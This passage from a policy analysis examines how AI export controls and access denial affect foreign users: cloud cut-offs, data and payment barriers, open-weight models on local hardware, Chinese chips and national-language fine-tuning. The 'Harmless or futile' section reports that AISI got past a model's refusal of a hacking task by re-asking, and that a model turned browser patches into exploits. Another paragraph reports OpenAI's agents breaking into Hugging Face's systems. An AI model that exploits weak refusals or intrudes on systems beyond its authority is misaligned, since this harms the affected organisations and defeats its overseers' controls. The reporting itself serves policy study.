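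The Nayara case shows that a company can lose its software because of a decision by a government that is neither its own nor its provider's, and that a provider with business in many countries may follow the strictest country's rules. Nayara was a target of the sanctions, so the case does not prove that cloud companies cut off firms at random. Nayara could sue in its home courts and got its service back within about a week. A smaller firm without ready access to lawyers might have waited longer.

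### Data, payment, distance and language

Even a willing foreign provider may be unable to serve some customers, because the law bars their data from leaving the country. Russia has required companies since 2015 to store Russians' personal data in Russia, and India's central bank has required payment data to stay in India since 2018. The EU allows personal data to go abroad if the destination protects it adequately or the parties add safeguards, but that permission can be withdrawn. In July 2020 the EU's highest court struck down the main arrangement for transfers to the United States, which was not replaced until three years later.

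A provider can meet these rules by running its model in a data centre inside the customer's country, but that requires shipping advanced chips there, which the supplier wanted to avoid. Even if the data stays in the country, a 2018 US law lets American authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad. Safety measures can also conflict with privacy commitments. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get round its safeguards, so a ministry that had promised patients not to store their data could not use Fable under those terms.

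Payment problems can block access as firmly as laws do. When Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian operations in March 2022, their cards issued in Russia stopped working abroad, and a Russian design studio could no longer pay a foreign software company without an intermediary. Customers elsewhere have a milder version of this problem if they earn a falling currency and pay for AI in dollars.

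Using a distant data centre adds little delay to text generation. Light travels about 200,000 kilometres a second in optical fibre, so a message to a data centre 12,000 kilometres away and back takes at least 0.12 seconds. By comparison, a model that writes 50 tokens a second takes ten seconds to write a 500-token answer. For an agent that makes a thousand calls one after another, the distance adds about two minutes in total. But a factory robot that must correct its movements a hundred times a second cannot rely on a model that far away, because each reply would arrive too late.

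The quality of a model's answers varies by language. In OpenAI's 2023 tests, GPT-4 scored 85.5% on a set of exam questions in English, 78.5% in Swahili and 62% in Telugu, which has more than 80 million native speakers. Newer models have narrowed such gaps. Customers may also pay more in some languages. Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues found in 2023 that the same text can take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. The extra tokens raise the price if the provider charges by the token, and they make the answer take longer to appear.

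### Making access more dependable

The simplest protection, already available to businesses, is to use several providers. This works well when one company has a technical failure or raises its prices, but less well when a government restricts access, because the leading American companies are all subject to the same government. Mayer Brown reports that on the day Lutnick partly released Mythos, another American developer launched its new models only to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request. Buying through several cloud companies did not help either, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resold Fable 5 and all lost access to it. *Fable's return and fallout* reports that their customers got it back later than Anthropic's direct customers did.

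A customer who wants real variety among suppliers must therefore buy from different countries. CEPA's *Mythos danger false alarm*, an opinion piece, claims that European and Asian customers have begun looking for "less erratic" suppliers and mentions cheaper Chinese models. Woodward and Rogoyski caution that Beijing could restrict its companies' models as well. Some customers also download an open-weight model as a backup, but this helps only if they have hardware to run it on.

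Few European firms had prepared for any of this. Birchall cites a survey in which 43% of organisations put cost and performance ahead of sovereignty when deciding where to run AI. The survey was by CUDO Compute, a cloud company with an interest in the answer. That choice may be sensible for each firm separately, since a week without the best model might cost it less than years of paying for a worse one.

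In April 2025 Microsoft promised to challenge in court any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and to keep copies of its code in Switzerland so that partners could continue the service if it lost. The promise covers only European customers and does not commit Microsoft to disobeying an order. It would have helped little during the June order, because 18 days is a short time for a lawsuit.

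Governments can also approve customers by name. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick's second letter listed organisations that no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5. Those organisations regained access quickly, but a government can later remove names from such a list. The list also favoured American operators of critical infrastructure, who were the least likely to be treated as foreign.

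Clear rules in advance would help everyone else. Mayer Brown suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security could publish a category for models with specified technical characteristics, so that developers would know which models need a licence. Anthropic is working with other companies to draft a common scale for flaws in safeguards. It would score each flaw on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. As of July 2026 both were proposals, and neither would bind a government that wanted to act faster.

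A notice period would be a modest improvement. The remote-access rule of November 2026 gives operators of existing services 90 days to obtain a licence, whereas foreign users of Fable 5 had no warning. Three months would be enough for the ministry to test another model and move its chatbot. A government would insist on an exception for emergencies, and officials regarded the Amazon finding as an emergency. But a promise limited to models already on sale, with narrow exceptions, would be easier to keep than a general guarantee of supply.

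Woodward and Rogoyski propose that states negotiate formal guarantees of access. The history of satellite navigation they recount suggests that such guarantees may provide little security. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, and Europe, though an ally, still paid for its own system, Galileo. They expect access to AI to be harder to guarantee, since private companies own the models and owe duties to their shareholders and creditors.

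An internationally run service could also sell a model's answers to any state that met agreed conditions, much as the nuclear fuel bank holds uranium for countries whose supply fails. Nobody runs such a service for frontier AI. Its founders would need chips, a capable model and a host country that would not interfere. They would also have to decide which requests to refuse, and members would probably disagree about surveillance and hacking. Regional groups might find this easier, and Woodward and Rogoyski include pooled regional capability in their strategy.

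Some policy advice would make hosted access less dependable. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that no single point of control will hold, and recommends that the United States and its partners limit training compute and also control access to models in use. This makes sense for a supplier worried about how a model could be misused, but ordinary users could no longer rely on hosted models on the grounds that the supplier cared only about training.

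### Which uses can move abroad

The table assumes a provider that is willing to sell and a customer that can pay.

| Use | Does foreign access substitute? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Answering routine questions, such as the ministry's chatbot | Yes, if data law allows | Many models are good enough, so the ministry can switch |
| Translating and drafting ordinary documents | Yes | An interruption causes delay but little damage |
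| Programming and research with agents | Mostly | Work can continue on a weaker model, with worse results |
| Fraud detection and recommendations | Through rented chips | Firms run their own models on their customers' data |
| Training a model in the national language | Only through rented chips | A hosted model cannot be retrained from scratch |
| Cyber defence | Only in part | The most useful models are the ones governments are likeliest to withdraw |
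| Emergency services and power grids | Only with a local backup | Even a few hours without service could be dangerous |
| Secret government work | No | The provider would see the data |
| Fast control of machines | No | The signal takes too long |

The uses marked "yes" probably include most of what small firms and public offices do with AI today, which favours narrow denial. But these uses need little hardware, so denying chips would have hurt them least anyway. A company whose agents work all day needs more computing and better models, and would lose more from an interruption.

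Whether firms from an embargoed country can use AI depends largely on whether suppliers elsewhere will sell to them. A Cambodian bank might rent chips in Singapore, use a model hosted by a Chinese company, or download a model and run it itself. If the Chinese service has no spare capacity and the Singaporean operator refuses the bank's business to avoid the paperwork, the bank needs its own hardware.

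## Running open-weight models on domestic hardware

A bank that no foreign provider will serve can download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines. Nobody outside the bank can switch the model off, and customers' data stays on those machines. The best open models are only months behind the best closed ones, and many of them fit on a single server. But serving a whole country takes far more hardware, and the models will fall further behind unless somebody keeps training new ones and publishing the weights.

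### Memory, speed and staff

The chips that run a model need enough memory to hold its weights, which take up

memory in GB = parameters in billions × bits per parameter / 8

Developers have traditionally stored each parameter as a 16-bit number. Rounding these numbers to 8 or 4 bits, called quantisation, cuts the memory needed to a half or a quarter. The table applies the formula to three models from the French company Mistral AI and two from Moonshot. The last column shows hardware that can hold the 4-bit version.

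| Model | Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | Hardware at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 14 billion | 28 GB | 14 GB | 7 GB | A gaming card |
| Mistral Small 4 | 119 billion | 238 GB | 119 GB | 60 GB | One H100 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 1,350 GB | 675 GB | 338 GB | Eight H100s |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB | Eight H200s |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | Sixteen H200s |

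Almost any office could run the smallest Mistral 3 model. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *NVIDIA-Accelerated Mistral 3 Open Models Deliver Efficiency, Accuracy at Any Scale* lists ready-made versions of it at several precisions, including 4-bit.

Mistral Small 4 needs one data-centre chip, and NVIDIA's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B* lists the A100, the H100 and several newer chips as suitable. The 4-bit version takes up 60 GB of an H100's memory, leaving 20 GB for the records of users' conversations. The model is also fast, because it uses only 6 billion of its parameters for each token. An H100 reads only about 3 GB to write a token, so it could in theory write about 1,100 tokens a second for one user, compared with 56 if it had to read the whole model each time.

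Kimi K2.6 needs a server with eight chips. Moonshot compressed most of the model to 4 bits but kept some parts at 16, so the file is larger than the formula suggests. Discoverer, a Bulgarian supercomputing centre, puts the file at 594 GB in its guide *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, and says running the model takes about 640 GB of memory. Eight H200s have 1,128 GB, which leaves plenty of memory for conversations. The *Kimi K2.6* guide for vLLM, a widely used free program for serving models, recommends the same hardware.

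Running a model at lower precision can let a country use an older server. According to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, the 8-bit version of that model needs a server with H200s or B200s, but the 4-bit version also runs on one with H100s or A100s. The loss of quality can be very small. When NVIDIA compressed DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 8 bits to 4, the model's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 89.49% to 89.33%.

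Models can be compressed further. Unsloth's *Run Kimi 2.6 Guide!* offers a version of Kimi K2.6 that takes up 340 GB, an average of less than 3 bits per parameter. Unsloth says this version generates more than 40 tokens a second on a machine with 350 GB of ordinary and graphics memory combined. NVIDIA's result does not show how much quality a model loses at that level of compression, but the guide suggests that a determined user can run a trillion-parameter model without a full server of controlled chips.

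The largest open models no longer fit on one server. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user's report, describes running Kimi K3 across two servers, with about 103 GB of weights on each chip. vLLM's *Kimi K3* also specifies two H200 servers. According to the cloud company Hyperstack, Moonshot, the model's developer, recommends 64 or more chips for efficient service. A state might therefore be able to run a model but pay much more for each answer than a company with better hardware.

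Running a model also requires people who can keep the system working. The engineers who deployed Kimi K3 on H200s switched serving programs because the first one ran into a memory bug, and most of the official instructions assumed newer chips. A large company can hire people to solve such problems, but a small country's health ministry would have to train them or bring them in.

A few machines are enough for a laboratory or a small firm, but not for a national service. The ministry's chatbot would need about 370 H200s, or 47 servers, to answer ten million questions a day with Kimi K2.6 under the earlier assumptions. Those would cost at least $12 million at the H100 price in MIRI's draft agreement. With the heavily compressed version, the ministry would need about 2,900 machines if each generated 40 tokens a second and served one person at a time.

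Many countries have little of this hardware. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 count in which 39 countries had public cloud data centres and only 30 of those offered GPUs. Anyone can download the weights, but the November rule has no licence exception for small purchases of advanced chips. A bank in an embargoed country can therefore run Ministral on a gaming card, but to get a server for Kimi it would need a licence, a Chinese supplier or smuggled hardware.

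### How far open models lag

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in general ability. That summer, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the lag in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises several narrower estimates.

| Estimate | What it measured | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined into one index | 4 months |
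| AISI, summer 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, summer 2026 | Long simulated network attacks | Almost 7 months for the best open model |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking benchmarks combined into one index | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | Models small enough for consumer graphics cards | A year or less |

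For the general estimate, Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day from January to May 2026 and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. The standard was lenient, because an open model counted as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of statistical resamplings of the scores. If Epoch AI had required the open model to have the higher score, the lag would have been six months. The average gap on the index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

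Epoch AI warns that the true gap may be wider, because leading companies do not release all of their best models and open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a four-month gap would become seven or eight months. It adds that some testers use open models through outside providers who may run them badly, which would exaggerate the gap on private tests.

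AISI compared models on 70 short tasks and on longer attacks through simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released by Z.ai in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On The Last Ones, the 20-hour attack described earlier, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. For most of 2025, AISI had found open models lagging by six to ten months, so the gap had narrowed. AISI doesn't assume open models will repeat the big jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. It also cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results.

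The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open model at its release but was still "significantly less capable" than the best closed American models.

The estimate for consumer hardware is the oldest in the table, and the best models have changed a lot since. If the pattern has held, a model that fits on a gaming graphics card can now do roughly what the best models could do in late 2025. That would probably be enough for the ministry's chatbot, which has little need for long reasoning.

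Open models have also become good enough for harder work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that hardly anyone used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. Open models can be much cheaper than closed ones. At the developers' own prices, one of AISI's long attacks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

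### Chinese chips

China is the only excluded state that makes AI chips in large numbers. The Korea Times reports that some Chinese companies were already running models on chips from Huawei and other domestic makers before the November rule, but preferred Nvidia's for training. Supporters of narrow denial would hope to see this split between running and training models.

Huawei's Ascend 910C is better suited to inference than its reputation suggests. In 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that it performed about 780 trillion operations a second, four-fifths of an H100's speed, and had nearly the same memory bandwidth. Each chip has 128 GB of memory, so eight could hold Kimi K2.6 with more than 380 GB to spare. Huawei also links 384 of the chips into a system called CloudMatrix 384. According to Silicon UK's *Chinese Companies Showcase AI Advancements*, this system beats a 72-chip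 Nvidia system on some measures. CloudMatrix uses more than five times as many chips, however, and by SemiAnalysis's estimate about four times as much electricity.

The number of domestic chips is a bigger problem than their quality. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the US export bureau, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026. If it did, and the chips ran as efficiently as H100s, then under the earlier assumptions a year's output could supply more than 500 million workers with light use, or only about 11 million with heavy use.

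A shortage of memory may keep chip output below such plans. AI chips need stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that CXMT, the main Chinese maker, produces a type that South Korean firms began shipping in 2022, and that only a fifth of what it makes is usable. Inference depends heavily on fast memory, so the shortage hurts it at least as much as training.

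Domestic chips would also have to replace a lot of foreign computing. The same article cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access accounts for nearly a quarter of China's AI computing and smuggled chips for another fifth. In an October study, cited in Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*, the institute projected that remote access would reach about a third by the end of 2027 without new restrictions. When those sources shrink, developers who trained models on them will compete with ordinary services for Huawei's chips.

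Training and inference have begun to compete for Chinese chips. DeepSeek failed to train a model on Huawei chips in 2025, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025), but is now reportedly training its next flagship on them. According to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, success would indicate that Chinese chips can handle large-scale frontier training. A year's supply of Huawei's Ascend chips would then have to cover both training and inference. A control meant to stop training could therefore make inference scarcer in China, even without any rule on inference.

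Other excluded states cannot count on buying Chinese chips. Kessler expected Huawei to deliver most or all of its 2025 output inside China. In May 2025 his bureau also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export rules, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. A Cambodian bank that does business in dollars might not want to take that risk.

### Russia and Iran

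Russian companies have built directly on Chinese models. T-Bank, a large online bank, based its T-pro model of December 2024 on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and the next version on Qwen 3. The search company Yandex said in 2025 that it had started training YandexGPT 5 Pro from Qwen's weights. Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, says it trained its GigaChat models itself.

They run these models mostly on imported hardware, since Russia makes no comparable chips in quantity. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia in five months, for about $300 million. Servers of that type hold eight AI chips each, or nearly 9,000 in total. Under the earlier assumptions, this is enough for light use by about 10 million workers. But Russian buyers had to go through intermediaries and could lose that supply at any time.

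In 2024, the Iranian company Part released Dorna, an 8-billion-parameter Persian model built on Meta's Llama 3. Researchers at the University of Tehran had earlier built PersianMind on Llama 2. Both models are small enough to run on a gaming graphics card. They show that American sanctions did not keep American weights out of Iran. However, reliable public figures on Iran's AI hardware are scarce, so it is hard to tell whether anyone there serves large models to many customers.

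### Harmless or futile

The spread of open models supports the conclusion that denying a state frontier training is harmless, because its hospitals and firms can still download good models, but also that it is futile, because its hackers can download them too. Supporters of narrow denial need the first conclusion and have to reject the second, though both start from the same fact.

The argument that restrictions are futile is strongest for hacking. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each. Developers of open models can do little to prevent this because, as AISI points out, they cannot monitor users or block accounts once they have published the weights. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused a hacking task, AISI usually got past the refusal by asking again.

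Gomes accepts that the benefits and risks of open weights are "inseparable", but he argues against restricting the weights because users without a lawful alternative would turn to smuggled chips and unmonitored services. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, values the same independence for governments, because a vendor cannot take away a model whose weights the government holds. The paper is a polemical preprint, but this point is plainly right, and it applies equally to governments that the supplier fears.

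A supporter can still reject the claim that restricting training compute is futile if serious harm takes a more capable model than ordinary work does. Released models would then be good enough to translate documents but too weak for the worst attacks. This is plausible for some pairs of uses, since a model can answer patients' questions without being able to design a pathogen. It is much less plausible for programming, where an agent that can find and fix faults in a company's software can also find faults in somebody else's. As coding agents get better at the work firms pay for, the gap between useful and dangerous ability narrows.

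A better answer to the charge of futility is that delay is useful. AISI calls the lag between closed and open models "preparation time", in which defenders with the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. This lag can help defenders without harming most users. The ministry loses almost nothing if its chatbot runs on a six-month-old model, but six months may be very valuable to someone securing a power grid.

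Open models already lag behind frontier models without any denial of compute, so a control adds security only if it lengthens that lag. A longer lag also does more harm to firms that rely on open models. If it grew from four months to ten, defenders would gain six months, but each of these firms would fall six months further behind its foreign competitors. The delay would do the ministry very little harm, but a software company could lose its customers.

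Defenders may also need open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, considers this overstated, because a criminal group can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. If Papadatos is right, delay helps defenders more than early access to open models does.

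A supporter could also say that the supplier fears only large-scale misuse, which needs many chips as well as a model. Denial could then still work despite the spread of open weights, but the protection would come from the shortage of hardware rather than the limit on training, and that shortage also restricts national services.

It is therefore reasonable to believe that denial is harmless but not futile for routine text work, which an older model does nearly as well, and for dangers that a delay of some months would reduce. This position fails for coding agents, because the excluded state's companies want the same ability that worries the supplier.

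### Who trains the next open models

Both conclusions assume that someone will keep training and releasing good open models. Training most of today's best ones took more computing power than a small company or country could easily spare.

Under a universal cap, new open models could never exceed the permitted size. Epoch AI's estimates show what each proposal would have allowed:

| Open model | Training compute | Under MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ | Under a limit of 10²⁵ |
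|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 5.5 × 10²³ | Allowed with approval | Allowed |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Banned | Allowed |
| GLM-4.7 (Z.ai) | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | Banned | Allowed |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | Banned | Allowed |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Banned | Allowed |

A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would allow very good models. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, just below GPT-5's 150 and far above the 126 of the original GPT-4, which took more than three times as much computing to train. Under MIRI's lower limit, nobody could train a replacement of the same size. If algorithms kept improving at the rate MIRI assumes, despite the draft's restrictions on research, a model as good as Kimi K2.5 could be trained within that limit after about two years.

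Some of the efficiency of open models may also come from distillation, and under a universal cap developers would have no new models above the cap to distill from. Progress below the cap could then be slower than the record of recent open models suggests.

Under selective denial, the suppliers can train freely, but their best models are mostly closed, and the controls target several Chinese firms that are leading developers of open models. Z.ai has been on the US list of restricted entities since early 2025. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the consultant Paul Triolo says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than other Chinese developers on overseas data centres with advanced Nvidia chips.

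Restricting Chinese developers' access to American technology has begun to slow the supply of new open-weight models. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, which cites people familiar with the companies, Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, and capacity inside China could not make up the difference. Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, and the new rule could delay the model into 2027. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, although Chinese developers may later depend less on foreign supplies.

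That delay would also affect a Cambodian firm that runs Kimi K2.6, even though the firm trains no models and the rule was meant to stop someone else's training run. Developers' finances could also reduce the supply of open-weight models. Hindustan Times reports that DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai are unprofitable and need to keep releasing new models to raise funds. A developer in that position might stop publishing weights and sell access instead. Alibaba already offers Qwen3-Max only as a hosted model, and Meta did the same with Muse Spark in April 2026, after years of releasing the weights of its Llama models.

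Some open models come from outside China. Mistral AI trained Mistral Large 3 on 3,000 H200s, and OpenAI and Google have published the weights of smaller models. Z.ai says that GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion parameters, matches models three or four times its size. If that is true and other developers can copy the design, they will need less hardware to keep supplying excluded states with models.

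If releases stopped altogether, models already downloaded would still work. The ministry could keep using Kimi K2.6 for years, adding new treatment guidelines to each question. A company that sells software abroad would be worse off, because its competitors would have new models while its own became increasingly outdated.

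## Fine-tuning and national-language models

A country can also improve an open model it has downloaded, or train a modest one of its own. Governments and universities use this mid-scale training, the third channel in the fourth premise, mainly to get better AI in languages that large companies serve badly. The national projects described below would all fit under a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP. MIRI's lower limits would ban several of them, including one whose main training run cost about $360,000, and export rules on chips can stop even the smallest projects.

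### Steps of adaptation and their costs

Suppose the health ministry has downloaded a 70-billion-parameter model that answers poorly in the national language. It has five options, from cheapest to most expensive:

- **Prompting.** Staff add instructions, sample answers and treatment guidelines to every prompt. The model's parameters stay the same, but each answer costs more.
- **Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA).** The ministry trains a small set of extra parameters on sample conversations and leaves the original ones alone.
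- **Full fine-tuning.** The ministry adjusts all the parameters, usually on a larger set of examples.
- **Continued pre-training.** The model goes back to predicting the next token, this time on billions of words of local text.
- **Training from scratch.** The ministry starts with random parameters and chooses all the data itself.

LoRA replaces each large table of parameters W with

W′ = W + BA

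where W has d rows and d columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. If d is 8,192 and r is 16, W holds 67 million parameters while B and A together hold 262,000, or 0.4% as many. Full fine-tuning needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the chips also store a correction and running averages for each one. That comes to 1,120 GB for this model, or at least 14 H100s. LoRA stores those extras only for B and A, so one H100 is enough if the ministry compresses the original model to 4 bits.

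The table uses the 6ND formula, except for LoRA, which takes about 4ND because it computes no corrections for the original parameters. The table also assumes H100s running at 40% of peak speed and a rental price of $2 an hour.

| Step | Text | Computing (FLOP) | Chips and time | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | None | None for training | The chips that already run the model | Higher cost per answer |
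| LoRA | 30 million tokens | 8 × 10¹⁸ | 1 chip, 6 hours | $12 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1 billion tokens | 4 × 10²⁰ | 16 chips, 18 hours | $600 |
| Continued pre-training | 100 billion tokens | 4 × 10²² | 128 chips, 10 days | $59,000 |
| Training from scratch | 15 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁴ | 2,048 chips, 90 days | $9 million |

Real projects use more compute, because developers try several versions and train in stages. *SEA-LION* (2025), a report on an earlier generation of Singapore's models for Southeast Asian languages, gives a figure of 1,024 chip-hours for post-training an 8-billion-parameter model. The training ran on eight H100s for more than five days.

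Prompting works well for facts that fit in a few pages, such as a dosage table, but it does little for a language the model can barely read. Continued pre-training can teach the language but may damage the model's other skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. AMD's *Continued Pretraining* describes training models on 50 billion tokens, mostly Finnish, with no mathematics. The 8-billion-parameter model became substantially worse at maths. Developers can limit the damage by mixing in material similar to the original training data.

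### Why countries adapt models

The most obvious reason to adapt a model to a national language is that general models can be very bad at some languages. AI Singapore, the programme behind SEA-LION, tested Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super before and after adapting it. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) reports the results on SEA-HELM, a benchmark that covers language skills, reasoning and local culture, with scores adjusted for lucky guesses.

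| Language | Original model | Adapted model |
|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 5.0 | 31.4 |
| Tamil | 21.8 | 56.4 |
| Vietnamese | 55.3 | 70.4 |
| Thai | 56.6 | 68.7 |
| Filipino | 66.9 | 71.0 |
| Malay | 68.7 | 73.3 |
| Indonesian | 70.8 | 73.1 |
| Average | 49.3 | 63.4 |

Adaptation helped most in the languages the original model handled worst. In Indonesian, which the model already handled fairly well, the gain was only about 2 points. AI Singapore also runs the benchmark. Its report compares the adapted models only with Nvidia's models, so the results do not show whether another general model would have done better.

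Under-served languages also take more tokens, so ordinary use needs more hardware. Nvidia's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, produces about five times as many for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as AI Singapore's earlier tokenizer did. If the ministry were in Cambodia and each exchange took five times as many tokens, its chatbot would need about 2,150 H100s instead of 430. That is nearly three times as many as a customer can rent without a licence under the US rule on remote access.

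More training on Khmer text does not fix this, because the model still processes the text in small fragments. A developer can add new tokens for the language, but must then train the parts of the model that process and generate them. AI Singapore kept Nvidia's tokenizer and left that work for later.

A model can be fluent in a language and still lack knowledge about the people who speak it. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026) tested models in Spanish on cultural questions, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini answered 88.0% correctly for Spain and 81.5% for Latin America. One likely cause of the difference is a shortage of local text. Tech Policy Press' *LatamGPT navigates the gap between regional aspiration and market realities* says Spanish and Portuguese together make up 2–3% of the training material in existing models. Some errors could do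 serious harm. Brookings' *Latam GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* reports that ChatGPT once translated "asylum" into a Haitian Creole word that does not exist.

Other reasons have little to do with test scores. A hospital may want to train on patient records that it cannot legally send abroad. Switzerland's universities wanted a model whose training data complied with European law. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team left out websites that had opted out of AI crawling, even if the pages had been collected before the owner objected. The team also used a training method that leaves some tokens out of the prediction task, so that the model does not learn to recite whole passages. A country cannot add such guarantees to a foreign model already trained on other data.

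Governments also want the skills to build AI models. bne IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* describes a project whose organisers want Latin America to build models as well as use them. The project involves more than 60 institutions and nearly 200 specialists.

### National projects compared with the proposed limits

Latam-GPT began with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The team trained that model further on 300 billion tokens, according to *Latam GPT* (Florez, 2026), a presentation by the head of its pre-training team. His estimate of six days on 128 H200s assumes that the chips run at their full theoretical speed with 8-bit numbers. At 40% of their theoretical 16-bit speed, the run would take about four weeks.

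Spain's ALIA project trained its model from scratch on computer code and text in 35 European languages, according to the *ALIA-40b Model Card*. *Latxa* (2024) describes a much smaller Basque project that trained Meta's Llama 2 on 10 billion more tokens. The table also includes DeepSeek-V3, a general model rather than a national-language one, because its developer works under US chip controls. DeepSeek trained it in about two months on H800s, which have slower links between chips than H100s.

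The training compute figures are 6ND estimates, except the one for Apertus, which comes from Hernández-Cano and colleagues. The last column applies MIRI's limits of 10²⁴ FLOP for new models and 10²³ for further training of existing ones.

| Project | Starting point | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Hardware | MIRI's run limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B, Switzerland | From scratch | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | Up to 4,096 GH200s | Ban |
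| DeepSeek-V3, China | From scratch | 671 billion, 37 billion active | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2,048 H800s | Ban |
| ALIA-40b, Spain | From scratch | 40 billion | 9.4 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | MareNostrum 5 supercomputer | Ban |
| Latam-GPT, Latin America | Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 300 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ | 128 H200s | Ban |
| Latxa 70B, Basque Country | Llama 2 | 70 billion | 10 billion | 4.2 × 10²¹ | A100s on the Leonardo supercomputer | Free |
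| SEA-LION v4.8 30B, Singapore | Nemotron 3 | 30 billion, 3 billion active | 150 billion | 2.7 × 10²¹ | 32 H200s | Free |
| SEA-LION v4.8 120B, Singapore | Nemotron 3 | 120 billion, 12 billion active | 33.5 billion | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 32 H200s | Free |

A ban on training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP would spare every project in the table, and a threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP would be more than 100 times the compute of the largest one. If frontier training means runs of that size, limiting it would barely affect national-language work.

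Starting from an open model explains most of the difference in size. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens, according to Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, so Latam-GPT's developers added only about 2% to the computing already used to train the model. Many adaptations are smaller still. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) mentions GAIA, a Brazilian model made by training a small Google model on 13 billion more tokens. That additional training would take about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

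The SEA-LION figures cover only continued pre-training. AI Singapore then post-trained the larger model for a day, starting with 112 H200s, which would add about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP at 40% utilisation. The two stages together would cost about $17,000 at the H100 rental price. During post-training, a Nemotron model with 550 billion parameters acted as a teacher, scoring the SEA-LION model's own answers token by token. Such cheap adaptation therefore depends on other developers publishing strong teachers as well as base models.

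### Post-training limits and ordinary developers

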